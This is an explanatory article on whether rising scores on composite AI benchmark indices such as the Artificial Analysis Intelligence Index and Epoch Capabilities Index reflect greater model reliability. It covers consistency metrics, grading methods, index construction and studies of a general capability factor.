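# Do composite AI benchmark scores show that models are becoming more reliable?

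## The question and the terms it needs

A composite AI benchmark score is a single number that summarises how an AI model performs on many tests. Two of the best known are the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (AA Index), from a company that tests AI models, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. Newer models have generally scored higher than older ones on both. Many readers take this rise to mean that models have become more reliable, but researchers disagree about whether it does.

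*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, which is how most published benchmark scores are measured. All five scored 100% when they had to succeed at least once in four tries. When they had to succeed every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question, they averaged 85.8%, and the best of them got 92.4%.

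### Benchmarks, graders and indices

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens benchmarks to standardized tests. The comparison fits well because every model gets the same questions and the same marking. Some benchmarks ask for a short answer, while others give the model a job that takes many steps and involves software tools. A model working this way is called an agent. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, has 66 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. A program then tests the result, and the agent passes or fails.

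When a program can't grade an answer, evaluators often use an LLM judge, a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that grades another model's output. According to the methodology that Artificial Analysis publishes for its index, the judge has much more to decide on some benchmarks than on others. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions, the judge only decides whether the model's final answer matches the correct one. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office projects, part of the judging involves comparing two models' submissions and picking the one with the deeper analysis or the one that looks more professional. The results of these comparisons go into an Elo rating, the type of score used to rank chess players.

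Grading with a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer has to meet, falls between these two. GDP.pdf, a benchmark about long professional documents, has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task. An answer counts only if it meets every criterion for its task. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 of its index in October, the best model passed 33% of the tasks on this benchmark. A score always depends partly on the marking rule, so a model could get 33% by failing badly on the other two-thirds of the tasks or by usually missing just one criterion in each.

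A composite index combines a model's scores on several benchmarks. The AA Index is a weighted average of nine benchmark scores. The leading model in October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. The ECI comes from a statistical fit to results on dozens of benchmarks. Epoch AI compares it with an IQ test and warns that an ECI value is meaningful only relative to other models' values.

Models read and write text in units called tokens, which are often parts of words, and companies charge by the token. Many models also produce reasoning tokens, which are text generated while working toward an answer. Users often never see this text.

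### One attempt, any attempt, every attempt

Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. There are three common ways to turn repeated attempts into a score:

- **pass@1** is the share of tasks a model solves on a single attempt, averaged over attempts where there are several.
- **pass@k** is the share of tasks it solves at least once in k attempts.
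- **pass^k** (read "pass hat k") is the share of tasks it solves in every one of k attempts.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k. Yao and colleagues argued that pass@k suits work that is easy to check. A programmer who can run tests on each candidate program needs only one good program out of several. An airline customer who wants to change a flight gets one conversation, and so does the next customer with the same request, so they wanted a measure that requires every attempt to succeed.

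Models that match on one of the three measures can differ on another. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each task on any attempt, and that attempts are independent. Its pass@1 is 90%, but its pass^4, the chance that it solves a given task four times in a row, is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A model that always solves nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth also has a pass@1 of 90%, but its pass^4 is 90% too, because its result on each task is the same every time.

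| How the model behaves | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |
| Always right on half the tasks, right 80% of the time on the rest | 90% | 99.9% | 70.5% |
| Always right on nine tasks in ten, never on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If a model solves a task with probability p, which varies from task to task, then pass@1 is the average of p and pass^k is the average of p^k. Pass^k is always at least pass@1 raised to the power k, and the two are equal only when p is the same for every task. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) derives this inequality and recommends using the gap as a diagnostic, because a large gap suggests that repeated attempts share some hidden cause of success or failure, such as the difficulty of the task.

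Real models fall between the extremes. On the retail half of τ-bench, GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, had a pass@1 of about 61% and a pass^8 of about 25%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. A large share of its failures must therefore have been concentrated on particular tasks, though many others were on tasks it completed in other runs.

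Users would prefer different rows of the table depending on what they know. Someone who can spot a wrong answer can rerun the model in the first row and will almost always get a right one within four tries. Rerunning the model in the last row is useless, but a user who has learned which task it fails can avoid giving it that task. Pass@1 does not capture these differences. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random.

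When a model has made only a few attempts at a task, raising its measured pass@1 to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. If the model succeeds in four of five attempts, this shortcut puts pass^4 at 0.8^4, or 41%. Yao and colleagues instead calculate the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only successes. There are five ways to choose four of the five attempts, and only one leaves out the failure, so their estimate is 20%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that the equivalent shortcut for pass@k gives estimates that are too low on average, and set out the standard estimator for that measure.

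Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a pass, which is easy with a test suite but harder when answers earn partial marks. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, sets the pass threshold at 0.75 out of 1. Moving the threshold to 0.70 or 0.80 hardly changed the order of models on pass^3. Moving it to 0.90 changed the order more, and the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.74, where 1 means the same order.

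Few publications report enough for a reader to work any of this out. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) says that many papers report only pass@1, too often from a single run, and seldom state the number of runs. The AA Index also mostly uses pass@1. When Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark several times, it generally averages the attempts, which makes the score steadier but discards information about consistency across attempts.

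Reliability here means how dependably a model gives correct output across repeated runs and reworded tasks, and how far people can foresee its failures and limit the damage. This is broader than pass^k. If two models have the same pass^k but only one signals uncertainty before it goes wrong, that one is more reliable.

### Two meanings of "verbose"

People who suspect that wordiness inflates scores may have either of two things in mind.

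One is the length of the answer that the user reads. A judge, human or machine, may grade a long, well-organised answer higher than a short one that is just as correct, so scores can rise without answers becoming more correct. The risk is greatest where the judge has most freedom, as in AA-Briefcase's comparisons of analysis and presentation, and smallest where a program runs tests. Some evaluators already correct for length. Artificial Analysis runs HealthBench, a test of replies to 5,000 health conversations, separately from its index and reports a length-adjusted score. To find out whether length affects a judge's grades, researchers have to change the length of an answer while keeping its content the same, and see whether the grade changes.

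Scores also depend on how long a model reasons before it answers. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the AA Index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, while the cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. GPT-6.1 Sol, a model from OpenAI, gains 20 points between its lowest and highest settings. These gains need not reflect a judge's taste, because a program that tests finished code does not read the reasoning behind it, and a higher score on such tests means the model solved more tasks. But a customer who pays for Opus 5.5's lowest setting gets a model that scores 35, whatever the headline figure is, and a company could raise its place in the table partly by letting its model run for longer.

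Studying reasoning requires running the same model at several effort settings, grading its answers by a method that style doesn't affect, and counting reasoning tokens separately from answer tokens. An experiment on padded answers provides no evidence about reasoning, and a jump in score at high effort doesn't show whether judges like long answers. Neither result shows whether the model has become more consistent. Testing that requires running it repeatedly at each setting.

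### Three readings of the rise

Epoch AI holds that rising scores reflect real and general progress, mainly because different benchmarks rank models similarly. Its *Benchmark correlations* compares 17 benchmarks and reports a median correlation of 0.73 between two benchmarks' rankings. The median is nearly as high for benchmarks in different subjects as for those in the same subject. For example, a model that does well at mathematics tends to do well at programming too.

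This agreement has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls "deep" and "contingent". On the deep explanation, one underlying ability drives performance on everything, so a developer who improves it raises every score. On the contingent one, there are many separate abilities, and developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Scores on an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for should follow the general trend if the deep explanation is right, but lag until somebody invests in that skill if the contingent one is. The essay leans slightly towards the contingent explanation, and Epoch AI also concedes that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which would make their models look more capable than they are. Progress would be real under either explanation, but the ECI measures capability.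 It is a further claim that models become more dependable as they become more capable, and that claim is much easier to believe if the deep explanation is right.

In *New Paper*, an essay on their study, Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University argue that reliability lags behind capability and will hold back the use of AI agents until developers work on it as a goal of its own. They distinguish accuracy, which concerns how often a system fails, from reliability, which concerns the nature of the failures. If they are right, we should expect measures of consistency and self-knowledge to improve more slowly than average scores, and companies to be slow to let agents work unsupervised even as the scores rise sharply.

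They acknowledge three ways they could be wrong. Their choice of measures is partly subjective. Accuracy might get so high that the remaining failures stop mattering, although they put that point at 99.9% to 99.999% for high-stakes autonomous work and doubt that current agents are on course for it. Reliability may also be improving quickly, even if more slowly than accuracy. Extending the trend in their data in a straight line would give perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect the trend to stay linear, because they think going from 90% to 99% will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

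Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, raises a different doubt, that benchmarks measure something real but are too poorly built to show how much of it there is. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he argues that model rankings have historically carried over from one test to another, but scores have not, and that even rankings become unreliable when they combine many tests. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, makes the same point about size. If one pupil gets six out of ten in a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but nobody would say 50% better. For an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent may be all that matters, whereas a system that makes scientific breakthroughs could be transformative even with a low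 success rate. On this view, sound tests should rank models in broadly the same order but show different gaps between them, and fixing a benchmark's faulty questions could change its scores considerably.

If that is right, it is a problem for both the Princeton claim and Epoch AI's. Whether scores rise *faster* than dependability depends on the scales used to measure them. As in the worked case above, consider a model that is equally likely to succeed on every task, with independent attempts. If its pass@1 rises from 50% to 60%, its pass^4 rises from 6% to 13%, a smaller gain, so consistency seems to lag. If its pass@1 rises from 90% to 95%, its pass^4 rises from 66% to 81%, a larger gain, so consistency seems to improve faster. The two cases differ only in the model's success rate. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise them,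 which avoids this problem but does not make a one-point gain in reliability equivalent to a one-point gain in accuracy.

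## How two composite indices are calculated

Artificial Analysis chooses the weight of each test in the AA Index, while Epoch AI uses a statistical model to determine how much each result influences the ECI. Both indices mostly combine average success rates, so a model's consistency from one attempt to the next has little effect on its score.

### The nine tests in the AA Index

Artificial Analysis divides its index into four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). The table shows version 5.0.1, from November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, a results page from the end of that month, lists version 5.0.2, which also has nine tests.

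| Test | What the model does | Weight | Attempts per task | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Office projects | 15% | 1 | LLM judges apply a rubric and compare pairs of submissions |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 5% | 1 | Program checks the final state of the apps |
| GDP.pdf | Questions on long documents | 5% | 5 | LLM judge applies a rubric |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | 3 | Tests, plus a rubric with an LLM judge |
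| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line computer work | 10% | 3 | Program runs tests |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks | 15% | 3 | Program runs tests |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics research problems | 10% | 5 | Grading server checks the answer |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual questions | 15% | 1 | LLM compares the answer with a reference |
| HLE-Diamond | Difficult academic questions | 10% | 1 | LLM compares the answer with a reference |

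*AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026), a note to an online gallery of model designs, gives four category scores for Mistral Large 4: 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. Their average is 26.05, and the model's official index score was 26.0. A model with 26 in every category would have the same index score, though it would score twice as high in science and much lower in knowledge work.

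### How much depends on a judge

Tests that check the result automatically account for 40% of the weight. The two Terminal-Bench tests run checks on the model's output, and the model passes a task only if its output passes every check. AutomationBench-AA inspects simulated copies of apps such as Gmail and Salesforce after the model has finished. In CritPt, the model answers with a number, a formula or a short program, which a server marks.

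Another 25% comes from AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, where an LLM judge checks answers against a reference.

Tests that rely on a rubric make up 20%. For GDP.pdf, the judge assesses one criterion at a time and sees the question and the answer, but not the source document. FrontierCode is meant to test whether the people who maintain a piece of software would accept the model's change. It combines a rubric with ordinary software tests because code can pass every test and still be too messy to accept.

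The remaining 15% is AA-Briefcase, which combines head-to-head comparisons with a rubric covering criteria such as using the right evidence and reaching the right conclusion. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) explains that this combination is meant to expose work that looks polished but is wrong or poorly reasoned. The judges come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to limit favouritism towards any one company's models, and one judge from this panel gives each verdict.

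### Where reliability enters the AA Index

Only one component, AA-Omniscience, measures an aspect of reliability directly. It contributes 10% of the index for the share of questions a model gets right and 5% for not hallucinating, which means abstaining instead of giving a wrong answer. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that its hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. Even at a weight of 5%, that fall of 41 percentage points adds about two points to the index.

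GDP.pdf's all-or-nothing rule is a stricter standard. If a model met each of a task's 13 or so criteria 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet them all in only about 34% of attempts, close to the best model's 33%. Real criteria are not independent, but the example shows how far a score under this rule can fall below the share of criteria met. Each of the five attempts counts separately, so a model gets credit for a fully correct answer even if it fails the same task on the next attempt.

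AutomationBench-AA penalises harmful side effects. Artificial Analysis divides the checks for each task into objectives, which the model has to achieve, and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the model must not break. A model that completes four out of ten objectives and breaks no guardrails gets 40% for the task, while one that completes nine but breaks a guardrail gets zero. This is a sensible way to score an assistant with access to company records, but the test makes up only 5% of the index. A model that broke guardrails on a tenth of the tasks would lose at most half an index point.

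FrontierCode has a similar rule that affects scores more. An attempt scores zero if it fails any of the checks designated "blocking" or if the model looks up the solution. Attempts that pass the blocking checks earn partial marks on the rest of the rubric.

The index leaves out other information about reliability. On HLE-Diamond, models are asked to state their confidence in each of their 1,000 answers, but the score counts only whether the answer is right. A model that reports 99% confidence in its wrong answers gets the same score as one that reports low confidence in them, if both have the same number of correct answers. When a company's service fails to respond, Artificial Analysis generally retries up to 30 times, so customers may experience outages that barely affect the score.

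The choice of tasks also removes some evidence of consistency. The index uses 40 of the 70 problems in CritPt v2, leaving out the 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. Dropping these makes sense for telling strong models apart, but if a later model failed some of them, its index score would not change.

### Why repeated attempts don't measure consistency

Five of the nine tests, which carry 55% of the weight, give a model three or five attempts at each task. On a test with 66 tasks and one attempt at each, the random error in a score is typically up to about 6 percentage points. Averaging three attempts at each task reduces that to about 3.6 points.

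The average doesn't show how the successes are spread across tasks, though. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, led Terminal-Bench 4.0 in late November with 67.2%, according to Artificial Analysis. With 66 tasks and three attempts at each, that is 133 successes in 198 attempts. If the model solved 44 tasks every time and one other task once, its pass^3 would be about 67%. If it solved 65 tasks twice and one task three times, its pass^3 would be less than 2%. Both patterns would add 6.7 points to its index score. The actual pass^3 is probably somewhere in between, and Artificial Analysis could calculate it from the attempts it already has.

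The question can't be answered for the other four tests, which carry 45% of the weight, because the model tries each task only once.

### Turning head-to-head results into index points

AA-Briefcase doesn't produce a percentage. Its result is an Elo rating, which has no natural top or bottom, so Artificial Analysis has to convert it before it can go into the average. The company first turns the rubric results into simulated matches between models, then combines these with the comparisons of analysis and presentation to get a single rating. It fixes the scale by setting one model, GPT-5.5 at medium effort, to 1000. The conversion is then:

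AA-Briefcase score = (Elo − 500) / 2000, limited to the range from 0 to 1

A rating of 500 or less therefore scores 0, and a rating of 2500 or more scores 1. GPT-5.5 scores 0.25, which at a 15% weight adds 3.75 points to its index. Between those limits, each additional 100 Elo points raises the converted score by 0.05 and the index by 0.75 points.

On the usual chess scale, a player with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, so the equivalent 0.75 index points can represent a fairly clear preference. In early December, Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 1811 Elo points and the 15th-place model with 1653. That 158-point gap equals about 1.2 index points, so AA-Briefcase has only a modest effect on the order of the leading models unless their other scores are close.

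An Elo rating also shows only how a model compares with others. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in June, Claude Fable 5 ranked first overall and first on the rubric, but it met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met more than half of the criteria. Newer models have since overtaken Claude Fable 5, but users still can't tell from a high rating how often a model's work would be fit to send out.

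The combined rating can also rise when one of its parts gets worse. GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 Elo points above its predecessor, which adds roughly 0.7 points to the index. Artificial Analysis found that it did better than its predecessor on the rubric and on depth of analysis but worse on presentation.

When Artificial Analysis adds a model to the index, it freezes the Elo rating used in that model's index score. The rating on the AA-Briefcase results page can still change as new models are added to the comparison. Raschka notes that anyone who recalculates an index score from published results may therefore get a slightly different answer.

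### How the ECI is estimated

Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the ECI as a combination of 41 benchmarks in which models score higher by doing better on harder tests. The index doesn't use fixed weights, and Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each test from the data. The approach comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers.

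Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability (its ECI value), and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

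The slope, α, determines how quickly the score rises as capability passes the difficulty level. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same estimated difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, the slope is 0.08, and a model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, the slope is 0.21, and 13 points are enough. A shallow slope usually means that a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, so the share that models can solve grows gradually as they become more capable.

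Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method at Epoch AI with researchers from Google DeepMind and described it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They chose an S-shaped curve because they expected scores to rise roughly in line with capability in the middle of a test's range and to flatten where the test is far too hard or too easy for the model. They also assumed that one number can describe a model's capability, which they acknowledge is not strictly true.

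### Comparing models that never took the same test

Most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The method fills in for the missing scores by using models that have scores on more than one benchmark.

Suppose an old model has taken only an easy test and a new one has taken only a hard test, and both scored 50%. We can't tell from these results alone which model is better. But a third model took both tests, scoring 82% on the easy one and 18% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 0.15, the formula puts the third model 10 points above the difficulty of the easy test and 10 points below that of the hard test. The new model is therefore 20 points ahead of the old one.

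GPT-4o mini is one of the models that provide such a link in Epoch AI's data. It scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and 7% on a much harder set modelled on a competition for talented American pupils. One link would be a weak basis for a comparison, partly because the slopes are also unknown. Epoch AI therefore estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Scores outside that range give little information about how far a model is above or below a test's level.

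This calculation does not determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would not change the predicted scores, because only the difference between capability and difficulty matters. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would not change them either. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at medium effort at 150.

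For every other model, Epoch AI publishes a range that should contain its true value with 90% probability, given the statistical model. Small differences in ECI deserve caution. In an early version of the data, GPT-5 had an ECI of 149.63 at high effort and 150 at medium effort, even though it scored higher at high effort on both of the maths tests shown for the two settings.

The formula has no term for consistency. A benchmark score of 50% has the same effect on the ECI whether the model always solves the same half of the tasks or has a 50% chance of solving each one. The fit allows for noise, but this noise is how far scores fall from the curve, not how much a model's answers vary between attempts.

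### Why progress looks slower near the ceiling

Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.15. The formula predicts these scores as capability rises in equal steps:

| Capability (C) | α(C − D) | Expected score | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.75 | 68% | 32% |
| 155 | 1.50 | 82% | 18% |
| 160 | 2.25 | 90% | 10% |
| 165 | 3.00 | 95% | 5% |

Capability rises by the same amount at each step, but the benchmark score rises by about 14 percentage points, then 9, then 5. On this benchmark alone, progress would appear to be running out, even though each step removes nearly half of the remaining failures.

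On the same curve, a model would need about 16 more ECI points to go from 90% to 99%, and about 15 more to go from 99% to 99.9%. This fits the Princeton researchers' view that the two improvements are about equally hard, but it isn't independent evidence, because it follows from the shape of the curve that Epoch AI chose. Ho and colleagues point out that errors in a benchmark can stop scores from reaching 100%, so real scores may not follow the curve that far.

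### What one point means

A one-point rise in the AA Index can come from different improvements. It takes 100 more correct answers out of 1,000 on HLE-Diamond, or 6.7 percentage points on Terminal-Bench-Science, which is about five more tasks out of 70. A model could also gain a point by cutting its hallucination rate by 20 percentage points or by adding 133 Elo points on AA-Briefcase. Only the cut in hallucinations would be direct evidence of better reliability. The total doesn't show which of these improvements happened.

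One ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. How much one more point raises a model's benchmark score depends on its current score. On the invented benchmark above, it adds almost 4 percentage points to a score of 50% but only 0.7 to a score of 95%. According to Epoch AI, a 5-point gain at the time of the index's launch corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes about half the time. One point would then correspond to tasks about 15% longer, still with a 50% chance of failure.

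The two indices also treat gains near the ceiling differently. If a model goes from 50% to 55% on a test with a 10% weight, its AA Index score rises by half a point. Going from 90% to 95% adds the same half point, even though it halves the failures. With the invented benchmark's slope, the ECI formula would put the first gain at about 1.3 points of capability and the second at about 5. The actual ECI would move less, because it also depends on the model's other results. The ECI's scale may still be more useful to someone who cares mainly about rare failures, as long as the last few questions on the test are sound.

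Comparisons over time need care with both indices. Raschka warns that AA Index scores from different versions may differ because the tests changed as well as the models. In October, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index to track capability over time on one continuous scale. Epoch AI designed its method for comparisons over long periods, but the method recalculates all values together, so a model's ECI can shift slightly when new results for other models are added.

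## Statistical studies: one ability or several

Different benchmarks tend to rank models similarly, which is the strongest statistical evidence that composite scores measure something real. Researchers disagree about why the rankings agree and whether one number is enough to describe this agreement.

### How to extract a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on very different tests, and proposed that a single "general intelligence" explained this pattern. Krakauer (2026) applies the idea to AI models in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* and warns against confusing a statistical pattern with its cause. A single number can summarise test scores well even if many separate abilities produce them, much as a share index summarises companies in unrelated businesses.

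The usual method starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark:

1. Rescale each column so that every benchmark has the same average and the same spread.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of benchmarks.
3. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. Statisticians call this the first principal component.
4. Compare it with the largest component in tables of random numbers of the same size, because even random numbers produce some apparent pattern.

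If there are p benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation r, the largest component accounts for this share of the variance (the differences between models):

share = (1 + (p − 1)r) / p

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found that 12 benchmarks on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard had an average correlation of 0.79, and that the largest principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance in scores. That share would be 8% if the 12 benchmarks were uncorrelated and 81% if every pair correlated at 0.79.

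Factor analysis is a related method that models only what the benchmarks share, leaving out whatever is specific to each one. It gives each benchmark a loading, which is the benchmark's correlation with the factor when there is only one factor. If a single general factor explains everything two benchmarks share, and their loadings are 0.9 and 0.8, they should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Correlations that differ much from these predictions suggest more than one factor.

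### How much one factor explains

Researchers have found a dominant factor in quite different sets of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used widely reported benchmarks, and *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) used tests of agents. Krakauer used five older tests, including school maths and programming.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by one factor or component |
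|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* | 8 | 54 | 74% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the studies transformed their scores differently and one used factor analysis. Samples of 8 or 19 models are also very small. Still, all four figures are above the 40% to 60% that Krakauer gives as typical for tests of human abilities. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar figure, almost 70%, for its own collection of results.

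A more demanding check is to hide some scores and try to predict them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, or 23% of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest, using a method that describes the pattern across models and benchmarks with two factors. The typical error was 4.6 percentage points. They also predicted the scores of 27 newly released models, using only the scores of older models and five scores from each new one, with a typical error of 4.8 points.

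These scores are too predictable to be mostly noise. Their predictability also means that a new benchmark often adds little to what we could have guessed about a model's average performance from the others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos add that running the new benchmark can still show where a model fails, which the predicted average cannot.

Every benchmark in their table contributes to the main factor in the same direction. But two of the five smallest contributions come from tests that matter for dependability: FACTS Grounding, which checks whether answers stick to a supplied document, and a test labelled "Safety". This is only weak evidence that the main factor reflects dependability less than other abilities, because a very hard maths test is also among the bottom five and many scores are missing.

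### When one number is not enough

Zhu asked whether tests of paid work measure anything different from academic tests. Four of the 12 benchmarks in the study simulate paid or practical work, such as handling bank customers' requests. In July 2026 the leaderboard listed 548 model configurations, each a model at one effort setting. Of these, 421 had enough scores to include, but the main results use only the 96 that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

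Zhu first checked whether these four formed a separate factor after adjusting every score for the model's release date. They did not, by the rule set in advance. Only one factor was larger than random data would produce.

Zhu then held out each work benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. This gain was small but statistically clear for linear prediction methods. With decision-tree methods, which were less accurate overall, three factors predicted worse than the simple average. Three factors also improved predictions of the academic tests, so the extra information was not specific to paid work.

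These two results are compatible because, with 96 models, a second factor has to be fairly large to be distinguished from chance, while a small improvement in prediction is easier to detect. A single index captures most of the differences between models on this leaderboard but leaves out some information a buyer could use.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used data on far more models, over 4,000 from a public leaderboard of openly available models, including their answers to individual questions. It compared six possible structures on six benchmarks. The table shows four of these structures. "Misfit" is how far the predicted correlations are from the real ones, and "prediction" is the chance that the structure ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one in data it was not fitted to (0.5 is guessing).

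| Structure | Misfit (lower is better) | Prediction (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| One general ability plus an independent one for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The same, but the benchmark abilities may be correlated | 0.04 | 0.77 |

A statistical model that treats abilities as unrelated predicts answers well but can't explain why results on different benchmarks are correlated. The most flexible model matches the correlations best but predicts answers badly, which suggests that it fits chance patterns in the data. Hardy and colleagues preferred a model with a general ability plus an independent one for each benchmark.

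The extra abilities don't always improve together. Models with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow directions, scored much higher on the ability specific to an instruction-following test. They tended to score lower on the ability specific to MuSR, a reasoning test, although that effect was less stable. So a technique can improve one kind of performance and harm another without the trade-off showing in the general factor. Reliability could suffer in the same way, but these six benchmarks don't measure reliability.

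Epoch AI also looked for a second dimension in the data behind its index. The largest component explained about half the variance, and the second was barely larger than chance would produce. The second component separated models that were good at operating computers and doing office tasks from those good at vision and advanced maths. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five models at one end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five at the other were all from OpenAI. It treated this as weak evidence for the "contingent" explanation, because Anthropic's work on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced maths. Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the errors of the ECI formula, which underestimated Claude models on a coding benchmark and overestimated several of them on a test involving images.

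The same main component appears from study to study, but the second component depends on which models and tests are included. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, the second component separates coding and long-document tasks from web search and competition maths.

An extension of the ECI replaces its single capability value with four, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent work and older question-and-answer tests, but none for consistency. It also includes human test-takers, who often find visual puzzles easy and specialist science questions hard. Many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can represent both. The four-value version predicted held-out scores much better than a single value, but the data filled only 6% of the table of scores. Repeated fits agreed on the four abilities only after the developers added assumptions, for example that new releases in a model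 family usually improve on older ones.

### Release date and model size

Scores on two benchmarks can correlate just because newer models do better on both. If release date explains half the variance in each benchmark and nothing else connects them, their scores will correlate at 0.5. In general, the correlation due to date alone is the square root of the product of the two shares of variance.

Krakauer found that a model's release date explained 47% of the variance in scores on a school maths test and 72% on a test of graduate-level science. Release date alone would therefore make the two tests correlate at about 0.58. The average correlation among Krakauer's five tests was 0.82, and it fell to 0.71 after removing the trend over time. The largest component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, the same adjustment reduced the main factor's share of the common variance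 from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty interval for that drop includes zero. Zhu also points out that removing the trend removes real progress along with everything else that changes over time.

Release dates therefore don't fully explain the common factor, but a wide range of dates makes it look stronger. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations. One of its tests covers models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models released that far apart in the same order. A company choosing between two models released in the same month needs scores that measure more than how recent a model is.

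Model size, the number of adjustable values in a model, may play a similar role. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size. Kearns found that a statistical method separating size from ability described the data better and predicted scores on new benchmarks more accurately. Hardy and colleagues found that their general factor rises strongly with size. Both studies used openly available models. Nobody can repeat the check on most leading commercial models because their developers don't publish the sizes.

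### Agreement between capability measures

Another way to check a composite score is to compare it with other measures of the same thing. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how fast AI prices are falling, estimated the capability of 782 models from 4,605 benchmark scores. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the ECI and 0.88 with release date, and agreed reasonably well with a ranking based on people's preferences between chatbot answers.

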